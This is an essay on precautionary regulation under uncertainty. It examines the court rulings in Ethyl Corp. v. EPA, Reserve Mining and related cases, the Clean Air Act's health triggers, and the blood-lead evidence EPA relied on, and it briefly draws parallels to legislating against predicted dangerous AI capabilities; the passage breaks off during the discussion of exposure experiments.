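# Acting on Suspected Harm: Ethyl Corp., Lead Industries and the Evidence Needed to Regulate Predicted AI Capabilities

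## The Clean Air Act's health mandates and the questions they leave to judgment

*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) and *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980) are court rulings on how much a government agency must know before it restricts something it suspects of harming people. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut the lead in gasoline. In *Lead Industries*, it upheld EPA's national limit on lead in outdoor air. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote the court's opinion in both cases. Both times, EPA had acted while scientists still disagreed about what low doses of lead do to people.

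Refiners had added lead compounds to gasoline since 1923 because they raise octane, which allows more efficient, higher-compression engines. By the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American motor gasoline contained them, and car exhaust accounted for roughly 90 percent of the lead in the air. Nobody disputed that lead is a poison at high doses. The companies and EPA disagreed about the smaller amounts that reach people from exhaust, in addition to what they get from food, dust and old paint. They also disagreed about how sure EPA had to be, and the statute was unclear on that point.

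Legislators face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence. A developer or a government scientist may forecast that AI models will soon be able to do something dangerous, such as shutting down a power grid without human help, before any model has done it even in a test. Officials cannot act on that forecast if the law requires demonstrated harm. But letting them act on any forecast would let them act on almost anything, so someone has to specify what evidence is enough.

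### How Congress hands a decision to an agency

An American agency's authority to make rules comes from statutes, as the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains, and the agency may not go beyond what a statute allows. In the Clean Air Act, Congress gave powers and duties to EPA's head, the Administrator, and briefly stated the conditions for using each. Congress did not decide how many grams of lead a gallon of gasoline may contain.

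Congress can take back a decision it has left to an agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, it can oversee the agency, repeal a rule, or amend the statute behind it. The overview also notes a standing complaint that the officials who write rules answer less directly to voters than members of Congress do. This complaint matters for the wording of health statutes, because a vaguer condition for acting leaves more of the decision to unelected officials.

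Procedure is supposed to make up for some of this. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies work, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule with its data, reasoning and legal authority. Anyone may then comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must base its conclusions on the rulemaking record, which consists of the comments, data, studies and expert opinion it has gathered, rather than on how many commenters favor each side. It may drop the proposal if the record doesn't support it. If it issues a final rule, it must include a statement of "basis and purpose" that describes the facts it relies on, answers the major criticisms and explains why it did not choose other options.

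EPA went through most of this cycle twice for gasoline lead, as the D.C. Circuit later recounted. It announced in January 1971 that it was considering controls. In February 1972 it proposed a rule and published a staff paper on the health hazards. It then took comments for 90 days and later for another 30, and held hearings in Washington, Dallas and Los Angeles. After reading the comments, EPA concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify the precise amount of airborne lead that endangers health. In January 1973 it therefore proposed much the same limits again, this time on the ground that exhaust adds significantly to the lead people already absorb from other sources, and it received more comments. In October 1973, in a suit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, the D.C. Circuit gave EPA 30 days to decide. EPA issued the final rule on November 28, giving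 refiners five years to reduce the lead in their gasoline to an average of half a gram per gallon. In response to comments from a majority of refiners, EPA calculated that average across all gasoline, leaded and unleaded.

### What a reviewing court checks

Petroleum refiners and makers of lead additives then asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the rule. Courts review a rule of this kind under the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* section, which directs them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law."

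In *Ethyl* the judges described this test as highly deferential. A court starts by presuming that the agency's action is valid, and it must uphold a decision that has a rational basis in the record, even if it disagrees with that decision. This is a lower bar than the preponderance of the evidence, the more-likely-than-not test used in ordinary civil suits. The D.C. Circuit also treated it as lower than the "substantial evidence" test that governs some other agency decisions. But the judges said that their inquiry into the facts still had to be "searching and careful", and the record ran to more than 10,000 pages. They reconciled the two demands by studying the science only to understand which evidence the agency used, which it discarded and what choices it had, and then deferring to the agency if its decision was rational.

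The court remarked that on the same record it might well have upheld an EPA decision not to regulate lead on health grounds. A ruling for the agency under this test therefore means that a reasonable official could have reached the agency's conclusion, not that the judges found gasoline lead harmful.

How strictly a court reviews an agency's decision can matter as much as the wording of the statute. Before the full court heard the gasoline case, a three-judge panel struck down the rule by two votes to one. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975) identifies two grounds for the panel's decision. The panel held that EPA had misread the statute, which the majority thought required more than a potential harm, and that the evidence fell short even on EPA's own reading. On the second ground, the majority said it was applying the ordinary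 deferential test, but it took the studies one at a time, found fault with each, and reasoned that a missing link in the agency's chain of logic could make the whole decision arbitrary.

The Reporter's commentary openly favored EPA and conceded that the evidence might not have won under a preponderance test. But its criticism of the panel's method is sound. If Congress lets an agency act on a threat, but a court requires every link between the exhaust pipe and the sick child to be firmly established, the agency again needs proof despite what Congress wrote. The full court vacated the panel's judgment in March 1975 and reheard the case.

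### Three questions and four provisions

A dispute over a health rule can thus concern any of three questions: what evidence the agency needs before it may act at all (the trigger), how strict the rule may be once the agency has met the trigger (stringency), and how closely a court checks the agency's reasoning on either point. Litigants conflate these questions, sometimes because it helps their case. The Act's phrase "margin of safety" governs where EPA sets a limit after it has decided to regulate, but Nalco, one of the additive makers in *Ethyl*, cited it as a sign that Congress wanted little proof before EPA began regulating air pollutants.

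The statutory text before the court in *Ethyl* dates from the *Clean Air Amendments of 1970*. Four provisions matter here. In the first, "his" refers to the Administrator.

| Section | Wording in 1970 | What EPA does | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | "in his judgment has an adverse effect on public health or welfare" | Must list the pollutant and publish the science on it | Trigger |
| 109 | "allowing an adequate margin of safety, are requisite to protect the public health" | Must set a national air quality standard | Stringency |
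| 202 | "air pollution which endangers the public health or welfare" | Must set emission standards for new vehicles that contribute to it | Trigger |
| 211 | "will endanger the public health or welfare" | May control or prohibit a fuel or fuel additive | Trigger |

Once EPA lists a pollutant under section 108, it must set national standards for it under section 109. Within 12 months of the listing, EPA must issue a document, confusingly called "air quality criteria", that sets out the latest science on the pollutant's effects. It must propose the standards at the same time and make them final within 90 days. Each state then has nine months to submit a plan for meeting them, and generally three years from EPA's approval of the plan to meet the standard that protects health. All this follows from the word "shall" in section 108, which environmental groups later relied on to make EPA list lead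 against its will.

Section 202 also uses "shall", though it gives manufacturers time to develop the technology and lets EPA consider the cost of compliance when setting that time. Section 211, the basis for the gasoline rule, uses "may", so EPA can choose not to regulate a suspect fuel. To regulate one on health grounds, EPA must first consider all the relevant medical and scientific evidence available to it, along with other feasible ways of meeting vehicle emission standards. Before an outright ban, it must also find that the ban will not lead to the use of another additive that endangers health as much or more.

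Section 211 also lets EPA restrict a fuel that damages emission control devices, such as the catalytic converters then coming into use. Congress required EPA to consider a cost-benefit analysis for those restrictions but not for restrictions based on health, which shows that it knew how to require more than the health provision does. EPA may also order a manufacturer to test a fuel or additive for possible effects on public health, including cancer and birth defects, without first finding that it is dangerous. The Act therefore sets a lower threshold for demanding information than for restricting the product.

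None of the four phrases specifies a probability of harm, a number of people affected or a minimum injury. They also leave open whether a change in blood chemistry without symptoms is an "adverse effect". The phrase in section 211 is especially awkward because "will" sounds certain and "endanger" does not. EPA took it to mean "presents a significant risk of harm", while the companies took it to require proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit chose between these readings in 1976, partly by comparing section 211 with neighboring sections. Congress reworded the triggers in both section 211 and section 108 in 1977, so the table does not fully reflect current law.

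### Two ways to be wrong

An agency that decides under uncertainty can restrict something that turns out to be harmless (a false positive) or leave alone something that turns out to be harmful (a false negative). The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators should weigh how bad each mistake would be and how likely it is. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* presents his argument and then tests it.

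The idea fits in one line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that a substance is harmful, *H* the net cost of leaving it alone if it is, and *R* the net cost of restricting it if it is not. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pH*, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Restriction is the cheaper gamble when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*R*, which is to say when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

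If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the more-likely-than-not test of civil law is about right. If a false negative is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold falls to 5 percent. By the same reasoning, requiring 95 percent certainty makes sense only if restricting a harmless product is 19 times as bad as tolerating a harmful one.

The D.C. Circuit thought that last figure was close to what the companies were asking for. In a footnote, the court observed that scientists will not usually certify something as fact unless the probability of error is below 5 percent, whereas a civil jury needs only a 51 percent probability that a claim is true. The comparison is a bit loose. The 5 percent convention limits how often chance alone would produce a result strong enough to pass if there were no real effect, which is different from requiring a 95 percent probability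 that the effect is real. This does not hurt the court's argument much, because the convention guards against false positives but not false negatives, and a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect.

A demand for proof is therefore not neutral. For a given body of evidence, a higher standard of proof produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Only better evidence reduces both, but gathering it takes time, and people keep breathing the exhaust in the meantime. The Environmental Law Reporter similarly argued that the panel that struck down the gasoline rule preserved the status quo only in form and in reality gave industry the benefit of the doubt.

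Page would often have acted on very little evidence. He thought a reasonable doubt about safety could be enough when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefits at stake. His rule suits products such as food colorings, which people can give up without much loss. An octane booster used in nine-tenths of the country's gasoline is harder to give up, so *R* is larger and the case for acting on doubt alone is weaker.

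The National Academies chapter argues that caution is generally protective only if three conditions hold. False negatives must be much worse than false positives, regulators must be able to pursue every suspected hazard without neglecting others, and they must be able to remove a hazard without creating a significant new one. Congress anticipated the problem of new hazards when it told EPA to look at the likely substitutes before banning an additive.

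The National Academies chapter's other objection is that few decisions are a choice between a ban and nothing. An agency can usually restrict a substance by degrees, and the chapter notes that partial cuts are easier to justify than bans. Analysts usually assume that each unit of exposure removed brings about the same health benefit, while the uses given up become more valuable as the total approaches zero. Removing the first grams of lead from gasoline would then sacrifice the least valuable uses, so by the inequality above EPA would need less evidence to require it than to require removal of the last grams. The law treats whether to regulate and how strictly as separate questions, but a sensible answer to one depends on the other. Mistakes about the size of a risk also do less damage when potency and exposure vary by degrees, because they make the limit somewhat too strict or too lax rather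 than leaving a potent hazard wholly uncontrolled. The chapter cautions that this argument may not apply to risks such as those from biotechnology or climate change.

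## How Ethyl Corp. read "will endanger"

A D.C. Circuit panel struck down the gasoline rule on December 20, 1974. Judge Malcolm Wilkey's majority opinion and a long dissent by Judge Wright followed the next month. The full court of nine judges reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four on March 19, 1976, adopting the reading of the statute in Wright's dissent.

EPA had read "will endanger" to mean a "significant risk of harm", but Wilkey's panel required more. EPA had to show that exhaust adds a measurable increment of lead to the human body and that this increment causes a significant health hazard. Wilkey remarked that even professional gamblers assess risks only from facts. He saw no difference between potential and actual harm in a case like this one. People were already breathing the exhaust, so "the best (and only convincing) proof" of future harm would be harm that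 had already occurred.

That argument has some force against a product that had been on sale for fifty years, since people would have had time to notice harm. The full D.C. Circuit answered that lead had been in city air at its then-current concentrations for only 15 or 20 years, and that the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Researchers could not find an unexposed comparison group, because everyone breathes the air, and they could not ethically dose volunteers to get results sooner. Under those conditions, the lack of proven harm is weak evidence of safety.

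### "Endanger" and its neighbors in the Act

Wright began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger." A hurricane endangers a town even if it turns back out to sea and nobody gets hurt. A law that allows an agency to act on danger is therefore precautionary, meaning that it permits action to prevent a harm before anyone has proved it. Ethyl objected that people know from experience what hurricanes do, but no community had ever seen lead from exhaust poison its residents. The court replied that people do know what lead poisoning is, and that there are never past disasters to cite for an unprecedented hazard. Congress had meant to spare the public from having to learn about such hazards through disaster.

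Ethyl also argued that "will" raised the required degree of certainty. The court thought the word meant only that there must be a danger, and it gave more weight to words that Congress had left out. In other statutes, Congress had written "clearly endanger" or "imminent and substantial endangerment". This is a fair point about drafting, though it means that "will" adds very little to the standard.

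The companies relied mainly on comparisons with other parts of the Clean Air Act. They said EPA could act on thinner evidence under section 108 (the listing of pollutants for national air quality standards) and section 202 (emission standards for new vehicles), so section 211 must require especially firm proof. Wright thought the comparison with section 108 weakened their case. That section applied to a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health, which he took to mean harm that is actually happening. Congress wrote "known or anticipated adverse effects" when it wanted to include harms not yet seen, as it did in section 109.

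He also saw a practical reason for the difference. Listing a pollutant starts the timetable for national standards and state plans, in which meeting the health standard takes priority over cost and existing technology. Congress might well want proof of harm before that process began. It then put the precaution into the standards themselves, through the margin of safety, whereas section 211 puts it in the test for whether to regulate at all.

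Section 202 helped neither side. It covered emissions that cause or contribute to dangerous air pollution, or are "likely" to, and Ethyl read this as permission to regulate merely likely dangers. The court pointed out that "likely" describes the link between the exhaust and the pollution, not between the pollution and people's health. Hydrocarbons, for instance, are not always dangerous themselves, but they react in sunlight to form dangerous smog. The resulting pollution must still endanger health, as under section 211.

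Wright's reading of section 108 helped his argument in the gasoline case but was hard to reconcile with another ruling. Eighteen days earlier, a federal court in New York had ruled that EPA must list lead under the same section, because EPA had already determined that airborne lead has an adverse effect on health. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) pointed out that if section 108 requires actual harm, it is hard to see how EPA could have made that determination, since the long record in *Ethyl* supported only a significant risk. The 1977 rewording of both triggers removed the problem.

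### Fibers in Lake Superior

The court cited as precedent *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), in which the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had interpreted "endangering" in the Federal Water Pollution Control Act. The evidence of danger in that case was much weaker than the evidence on lead.

Reserve Mining processed taconite, a low-grade iron ore, at Silver Bay, Minnesota. It crushed the ore, drew out the iron with magnets and flushed the rest, about 67,000 tons a day, into Lake Superior. Minnesota had given it a permit in 1947 on the theory that the waste would sink into a trough 900 feet deep. The Justice Department sued on February 17, 1972, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*. For more than a year the suit was an ordinary pollution case. In June 1973 the plaintiffs raised a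 danger to health, contending that the waste contained fibers practically identical to amosite, a form of asbestos, and that people were breathing them in Silver Bay and drinking them in Duluth. After 139 days of trial, the district court ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which meant closing it.

The Eighth Circuit suspended that order within two days. In June 1974 three of its judges extended the suspension after finding no demonstrable hazard. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) read their decision as rejecting the view that, once plaintiffs have made an initial showing, the company should have to prove its product safe because it has better access to the information. When the full Eighth Circuit decided the appeal in March 1975, it also left the burden of proof on the plaintiffs, but it held that they did not have to prove very much.

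The plaintiffs could not have proved much about the danger of drinking the water. Studies had linked asbestos to cancer in people who inhaled it, most of them workers, but nobody knew whether swallowing it was harmful. Researchers working for the trial court examined tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years and found virtually no fibers from the plant. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, had testified beforehand that he would take such a result to mean there was no danger so far. After the results came in, the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. Experiments on whether fibers pass through the gut wall in rats gave conflicting results.

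The plaintiffs' best evidence was that asbestos workers died of gastrointestinal cancer at two to three times the expected rate, perhaps because they coughed up fibers and then swallowed them. One of their experts calculated that a Duluth resident would swallow about two-thirds as many fibers in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four, but he assumed twice the average concentration that the trial court found. An expert for Reserve, using different assumptions, concluded that people would match a worker's exposure only if they drank water containing several hundred million fibers per liter for 60 years.

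The evidence on the air was better. Inhaled asbestos causes cancer, and the air in Silver Bay contained more fibers than the air in St. Paul, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Other studies had found mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, in people who had only lived near an asbestos plant or with someone who worked in one. But the sampling covered only a few days, and the concentration was far below the legal limit for workplaces.

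The Eighth Circuit relied most on the testimony of Arnold Brown, a Mayo Clinic pathologist whom the trial court had appointed as a neutral expert. Brown said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone would get cancer from the air or the water, but that as a physician he thought a known human carcinogen should not be in either, at least until someone knew what level was safe.

The court agreed that harm was not more likely than not, and that nobody could forecast a rise in cancer rates. But it held that "endangering" covers potential as well as actual harm, and that the discharge met this test because the fibers might cause cancer under "an acceptable but unproved medical theory". This created a "reasonable medical concern", which was enough to justify an order to stop the discharge.

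The Eighth Circuit did not think the suspected harm justified ordering Reserve to stop immediately. The plant employed about 3,000 people and produced about 12 percent of the country's iron ore. The steelworkers' union argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the water would, and the court found this somewhat persuasive. Reserve had also offered to spend $243 million on moving its waste to land and filtering its air emissions. The court therefore gave the company a "reasonable time" to make these changes. It suggested that Minnesota rule on a disposal site within about a year of the final appeal, after which Reserve could have time to build. If the two could not agree on a site, Reserve would have one more year to wind down. Meanwhile, the affected towns would continue to receive filtered water.

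The court set a faster schedule for the air emissions than for the water discharge because the evidence that inhaled fibers cause cancer was stronger. The company, the fibers and the disease were the same in both claims. Reserve had to start planning and installing controls right away, and to bring the fiber count in Silver Bay down to a level like St. Paul's. The court also let either side ask for a new timetable if the science changed.

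Appeals in the case went on until 1980. According to EBSCO, studies that Selikoff and others began in 1973 failed to confirm any serious threat from the drinking water. Those studies could not settle the question, since asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop and the plant had opened only in 1955. If the water was harmless, the gradual order was a much less expensive mistake than immediate closure would have been. Some of the expense would have been worthwhile anyway, because the government had been trying to stop the dumping since 1969, before anyone raised the question of asbestos. If the medical theory was right, filtering the water would have made the delay less harmful.

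*Reserve Mining* was a less independent precedent than it looks. The Eighth Circuit took much of its reading of "endangering" from Wright's dissent in the first gasoline decision, three days before the D.C. Circuit vacated that decision. A year later, Wright cited the Eighth Circuit as support for his own position, acknowledging that it had drawn on his dissent. The Eighth Circuit's five judges were at least unanimous, and they had applied this reading to a very difficult set of facts.

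### Danger as probability and severity

Ethyl also argued that even if the Act did not require actual harm, it required probable harm. Webster's supported this reading, defining "endanger" as bringing someone into peril of "probable harm or loss". The D.C. Circuit acknowledged the definition but rejected the argument. In its view, danger has no fixed probability threshold because it depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so the public can be endangered by a small chance of a grave harm or a large chance of a lesser one.

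From *Reserve Mining* the court drew a general rule, that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this is a formula. If *p* is the probability of the harm and *H* its severity, there is a danger whenever *pH* reaches some constant *k*, or

*p* ≥ *k* / *H*.

A harm ten times as severe would then need to be only a tenth as likely. But the court never put a value on *k* and had no scale for *H*. It declined even to say whether cancer is worse than lead poisoning, calling the comparison "a bizarre exercise in balancing horrors". The formula also leaves out the burden of the restriction, which matters in a full comparison of restricting something harmless with failing to restrict something harmful.

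It is safer to read the rule as meaning only that worse harms need less probability to justify regulation, and a footnote in the opinion limits even that. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit had allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to give minimal attention to the worst class of reactor accident, which would be horrible but which the court considered extremely improbable. A harm that is certain but trivial might also not justify government action. *Ethyl* therefore does not support the idea that a sufficiently large *H* justifies regulation however small *p* is.

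Gasoline lead was not close to those limits. EPA had found a "significant" risk, which the court placed below Ethyl's "probable" harm and well above the "reasonable medical concern" in *Reserve Mining*. Because lead poisoning is severe and exposure was widespread, EPA could regulate a significant risk of it as a danger. The court did not need to decide how remote a risk could be and still count as a danger.

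The court also observed that EPA, like the Eighth Circuit, had chosen a gradual remedy, ordering a phased reduction of lead in gasoline to a level it considered safe rather than a ban. The parallel is suggestive but not part of the holding. Section 211 allows EPA to "control or prohibit" an additive once it has met the trigger, and the court did not say that weaker evidence limits EPA to the milder choice. In *Reserve Mining*, the water statute required the judge to consider "the public interest and the equities of the case" when framing an order. A legislature that wants the remedy to depend on the strength of the evidence would do better to write that into the law than to rely on *Ethyl*.

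### What EPA may reason from

The companies also argued that, whatever degree of risk the law required, EPA had to establish it with facts and could not make policy judgments about it. They could cite the 1970 House debate in support. Harley Staggers, chairman of the committee that wrote the House bill, had told a colleague that the government could ban lead if it had "proven this by facts". His bill would have required "specific findings derived from relevant medical and scientific evidence", including a finding that no other feasible method would meet the vehicle emission standards.

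The Senate bill did not contain that language, and the committee that reconciled the two versions dropped it. The final Act required EPA only to consider the evidence and the alternatives. The court concluded that Congress had accepted that deciding whether something is dangerous is partly a policy decision.

A neighboring provision supported this reading. For fuels that damage emission control devices, Congress still required findings and deleted only the word "specific". The difference makes sense because engineers can test whether lead ruins a catalytic converter, but no test could show in advance what a lifetime of city air does to a child. The D.C. Circuit had already made the same distinction in *Amoco Oil v. EPA* (1974), a case about the sale of unleaded gasoline. It would require proper attention to the facts where a rule depended on facts, but only "adequate reasons and explanations"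 where the rule depended on policy choices, risk assessments or predictions at the frontier of science.

The court admitted that the committee never explained the deletion, which weakens this argument. Still, the companies were asking judges to put back a requirement that Congress had taken out. The dissenting judges thought that a duty to consider the medical and scientific evidence implied a duty to decide on that evidence alone. The Environmental Law Reporter called this overextended, and it does seem to read a lot into the word "consider".

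The court then specified what EPA's Administrator may draw conclusions from:

- relationships between facts that he suspects but cannot completely substantiate
- trends among facts
- theoretical projections from imperfect data
- preliminary data that have value as evidence but that scientists would not yet certify as fact

EPA made a projection, for example, when it calculated how much lead a man breathing city air would absorb. The court limited this freedom to cases where the statute is precautionary, the evidence is hard to get, uncertain or conflicting because the question is at the frontier of science, the rule protects public health, and an expert administrator makes the decision. In such a case, the court said, "we will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

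The court did not allow the Administrator to rely on "hunches or wild guesses". He must take account of the available facts, consider all the information before him and justify his conclusion rationally. A court can then check whether the conclusion follows from something in the record, even if it cannot check whether the conclusion is true.

In *Ethyl*, EPA could reason from suspected relationships, but it had to conclude that there was a significant risk, and it did. Under the holding, EPA must determine that exhaust significantly increases people's total exposure to lead and thereby causes a significant risk of harm. The common summary that an agency may regulate on suspicion leaves out this requirement. An official who merely suspected that an additive might be dangerous, and could say nothing about how likely or how serious the harm was, would not meet the test.

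One sentence in the opinion does favor the looser reading. EPA argued in part that children swallow lead dust from exhaust, though it called this a hypothesis. Wright wrote that "a supportable and reasonable hypothesis may well form the basis for regulations" under section 211. But EPA offered the dust hypothesis only as additional support for its main case, which was about inhaled lead. The court did not have to decide whether a hypothesis would have been enough on its own, so the remark carries little weight as precedent.

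### Adding up the sources of lead

Ethyl's other legal argument, about causation, was that lead from gasoline had to endanger health "in and of itself", without counting the lead people get from food, water, paint and other sources. The phrase came from a speech by Senator Howard Baker. In context, Baker was distinguishing additives that harm health directly from additives that harm it by disabling emission controls, and he was not talking about multiple sources.

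The court answered with a numerical example. Lead exposure is usually measured by the blood lead level, in micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood (nearly the same as per deciliter). Symptoms of poisoning may appear at levels of 50 to 60. If lead from air and lead from food would each produce a level of 30, neither would be dangerous alone, but together they would bring the level to a dangerous 60. If EPA had to judge each source in isolation, it could find them all harmless while people were being poisoned. The court compared judging a source this way to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill in a suicide attempt.

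Even Wilkey's panel had called it "preposterous" to ignore the other sources entirely. It would count them as background, but it wanted EPA to identify how much lead exhaust added and prove that this added amount caused a significant hazard. The full court did not think this could be measured, because lead atoms in the blood are interchangeable whatever their source, and people's diets vary so much that the contribution from the air is hard to pick out. EPA could instead judge whether exhaust added significantly to a dangerous total.

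Under that qualification, a trace source, such as a factory that added a tiny amount of lead to a dangerous total, would not be endangering the public. The separate effect of exhaust also still mattered in deciding whether cutting it would do any good. Food was the largest source of lead for most people, but EPA regarded it as much harder to control. The agency chose gasoline because it was a significant source that could readily be reduced. This is a sensible way to choose a target, although how easily a source can be reduced has no bearing on how dangerous it is.

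### The duty to look at the substitute

As the Act required, EPA first considered controlling the exhaust through vehicle standards, which would have let manufacturers choose their own methods. It rejected devices that trap lead in the exhaust system because the lead was coming from cars already on the road, and Section 202 covers only new vehicles. Most new cars would soon need unleaded gasoline anyway to protect their catalytic converters.

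The Act allowed EPA to ban an additive only if the substitute was less dangerous, but EPA did not have to show that the substitute was safe. This comparison was the only thing Congress expressly required the Administrator to "find" before regulating on health grounds.

It was unclear whether the condition applied, because this part of the Act mentions only prohibition and EPA was reducing lead rather than prohibiting it. But a partial cut can also push refiners toward a worse substitute. The court left the point undecided because EPA had made the finding anyway. It also held that, where the comparison involves prediction, EPA need only give adequate reasons, much as it does for the danger itself.

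Everyone expected refiners to make up the lost octane with aromatic hydrocarbons, whose average share of gasoline would rise from 22 to 29 percent, partly because of the earlier rule on unleaded gasoline. Burning more of them can produce more polynuclear aromatic compounds, some of which cause cancer. EPA concluded that this was a lesser danger than lead. Cars and the refineries that supply them accounted for only about 2 percent of emissions of these compounds, and emission controls were reducing the cars' contribution.

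Nalco objected that EPA had since suspended some of the stricter emission standards on which that forecast relied. The court replied that EPA had already worked out what would happen in that case. EPA projected that emissions of the compounds would fall 69 percent between 1973 and 1980 with the lead rule, and 72 percent without it. The court called this a difference of only 3 percent. Emissions in 1980 would be about a tenth higher with the rule, at 31 percent of the 1973 amount rather than 28 percent. But the source had started at 2 percent of the total, so the rule would still add very little to what people breathed.

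## The evidence on gasoline lead and the judges who found it too weak

To show that exhaust "will endanger" public health, EPA argued that many people already had too much lead in their blood, that they absorbed a significant share of it by breathing, and that city children probably took in additional lead by swallowing dust. No single study established all of this, and the D.C. Circuit described the results as "inconclusive but suggestive". Five judges thought that was enough, but four disagreed, and some of their criticisms are hard to answer.

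### How many people had too much lead

The U.S. Public Health Service regarded a blood lead level of 80 µg as unmistakable poisoning, and a level between 50 and 79 as a reason to examine the patient immediately. In adults and older children, it treated 40 or more as a sign of undue exposure. EPA adopted 40 as its warning level, saying it would be "prudent" to prevent exposure that takes people past it, but did not claim that people fall ill at 40. Some studies suggested subtle effects between 40 and 60, and at even lower levels in children, but EPA thought this evidence was too weak to justify a lower warning level.

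EPA estimated that up to 25 percent of preschool children in substandard housing were over the threshold of 40, and the companies disputed only where the lead came from. Few adults had levels that high. The Seven Cities study, a survey of American cities and their suburbs that EPA had helped to fund, found three people out of 1,935 at 40 or above. The chemical company du Pont, one of the challengers, sponsored a study of 150 people that found one man above 40. The researchers believed that he drank moonshine whiskey, which can contain lead.

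EPA relied instead on people who work near traffic, such as police officers, mail carriers and parking attendants, who more often had high lead levels. The court accepted these groups as an early warning because they breathed the same air as everyone else, but for longer and where it was most polluted, and the general public might reach similar levels without controls. The companies answered that workplace safety law should protect such workers, but the court could not see how it could do so without giving mail carriers gas masks.

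### How much lead city air could add

EPA began with an experiment in which the toxicologist Robert Kehoe gave one man, known as S.W., 300 µg of lead a day on top of the 300 µg in his ordinary food. The man's blood lead level reached 40. An adult absorbs about 10 percent of the lead he swallows, so S.W. was absorbing about 60 µg a day. EPA therefore took 60 µg as the daily absorption that produces a level of 40, and asked how much of that lead could come from city air.

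An average diet contains 200 to 300 µg of lead a day, of which the body absorbs 20 to 30. EPA assumed that a "standard man" breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day and absorbs 30 percent of the lead in it. If the air contains 5 µg of lead per cubic meter, he absorbs

20 m³ × 5 µg/m³ × 0.30 = 30 µg a day.

A man who absorbs 30 µg of lead from polluted air and another 30 µg from food reaches a blood lead level of 40 within a year. Parts of several large American cities had air that polluted.

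The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. EPA also ran the calculation for a man who breathes only 15 cubic meters of air a day, and with absorption rates of 17 and 37 percent. With 30 µg coming from food, those figures put the dangerous concentration between about 4 and 12 µg per cubic meter, and no city's air came near 12. The D.C. Circuit noted that in at least half of the situations EPA considered, lead concentrations already found in some cities' air would produce an elevated level. That satisfied the judges, who were deciding only whether EPA could rationally use the calculation.

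The companies attacked the new calculation as a revival of an equation that EPA had already dropped. The old equation predicted a person's blood lead level directly from the lead in the air he breathed, and it failed because people's diets vary so much. The new calculation included diet and was meant only to describe what would happen under stated conditions, so the companies' objection did not apply to it.

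### Comparing people who breathe different air

Epidemiologists looked for the same effect in ordinary populations, where differences in diet could hide what the air contributes.

The Seven Cities Study found no statistically significant correlation between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. New Yorkers, for example, breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. Within each metropolitan area, however, city residents consistently had more lead in their blood than suburban residents, who breathed cleaner air, and the researchers thought airborne lead was the most probable reason. EPA discounted the comparison between cities because diets might differ between them, and relied instead on the comparison within metropolitan areas, where it assumed people ate more alike. After reanalyzing the data with more refined methods, EPA's scientists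 calculated that chance alone would produce the association less than once in 1,000 times.

Carl Shy of EPA concluded from the same study that the association was small, with the difference in air lead accounting for only 3 percent of the difference in blood lead between city and suburb. An unpublished study in Japan, where the air contained much less lead, similarly found no clear relationship overall, but slightly higher levels in more urban areas.

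Du Pont's researchers had tested five groups of 30 people in four cities, and they too found no significant correlation overall. In Los Angeles, the only city where they tested two groups, taxi drivers who breathed air with about 6 µg of lead per cubic meter had blood lead levels about 25 percent higher than office workers who breathed air with about 3. EPA counted this in its favor. But the drivers' blood lead averaged only 24.6 µg, and by EPA's calculation a man who breathed such air and ate an average diet would have about 40. The calculation is therefore more useful as evidence that air contributes to blood lead than as a forecast of how many people would pass the warning level.

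The D.C. Circuit thought the Daines study of women living near two highways was perhaps the most important of the population studies, because it compared women only with others in the same neighborhood.

| Women tested | Distance from highway (m) | Lead in air (µg/m³) | Average blood lead (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, over two years | 3.7 | 4.60 | 23.1 |
| | 38.1 | 2.41 | 17.4 |
| | 121.9 | 2.24 | 17.6 |
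| White women, over three months | 33.5 | 1.95 | 15.7 |
| | 457 | 1.73 | 16.1 |

In the first neighborhood, the women beside the road had about a third more lead in their blood than the women farther away. In the second, which the companies cited, the women nearer the highway had slightly less, but lead in the air barely differed between the two distances, so no one should have expected a difference in blood. The study's weakness is that its finding depends on one group living within four meters of a highway. Nobody measured what those women ate, and even they averaged far less than 40.

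### Controlling what people ate

Two experiments separated the effect of lead in air from that of lead in food. In Albany, New York, volunteer prisoners lived for weeks in a sealed chamber, breathing a set amount of lead for 23 hours a day. A control group ate the same food in nearly lead-free air, and their blood lead hardly changed. Among prisoners who breathed 3.2 µg per cubic meter, average blood lead rose from 19 to 25 in 11 weeks. Among those who breathed 10.9 µg, it rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks.

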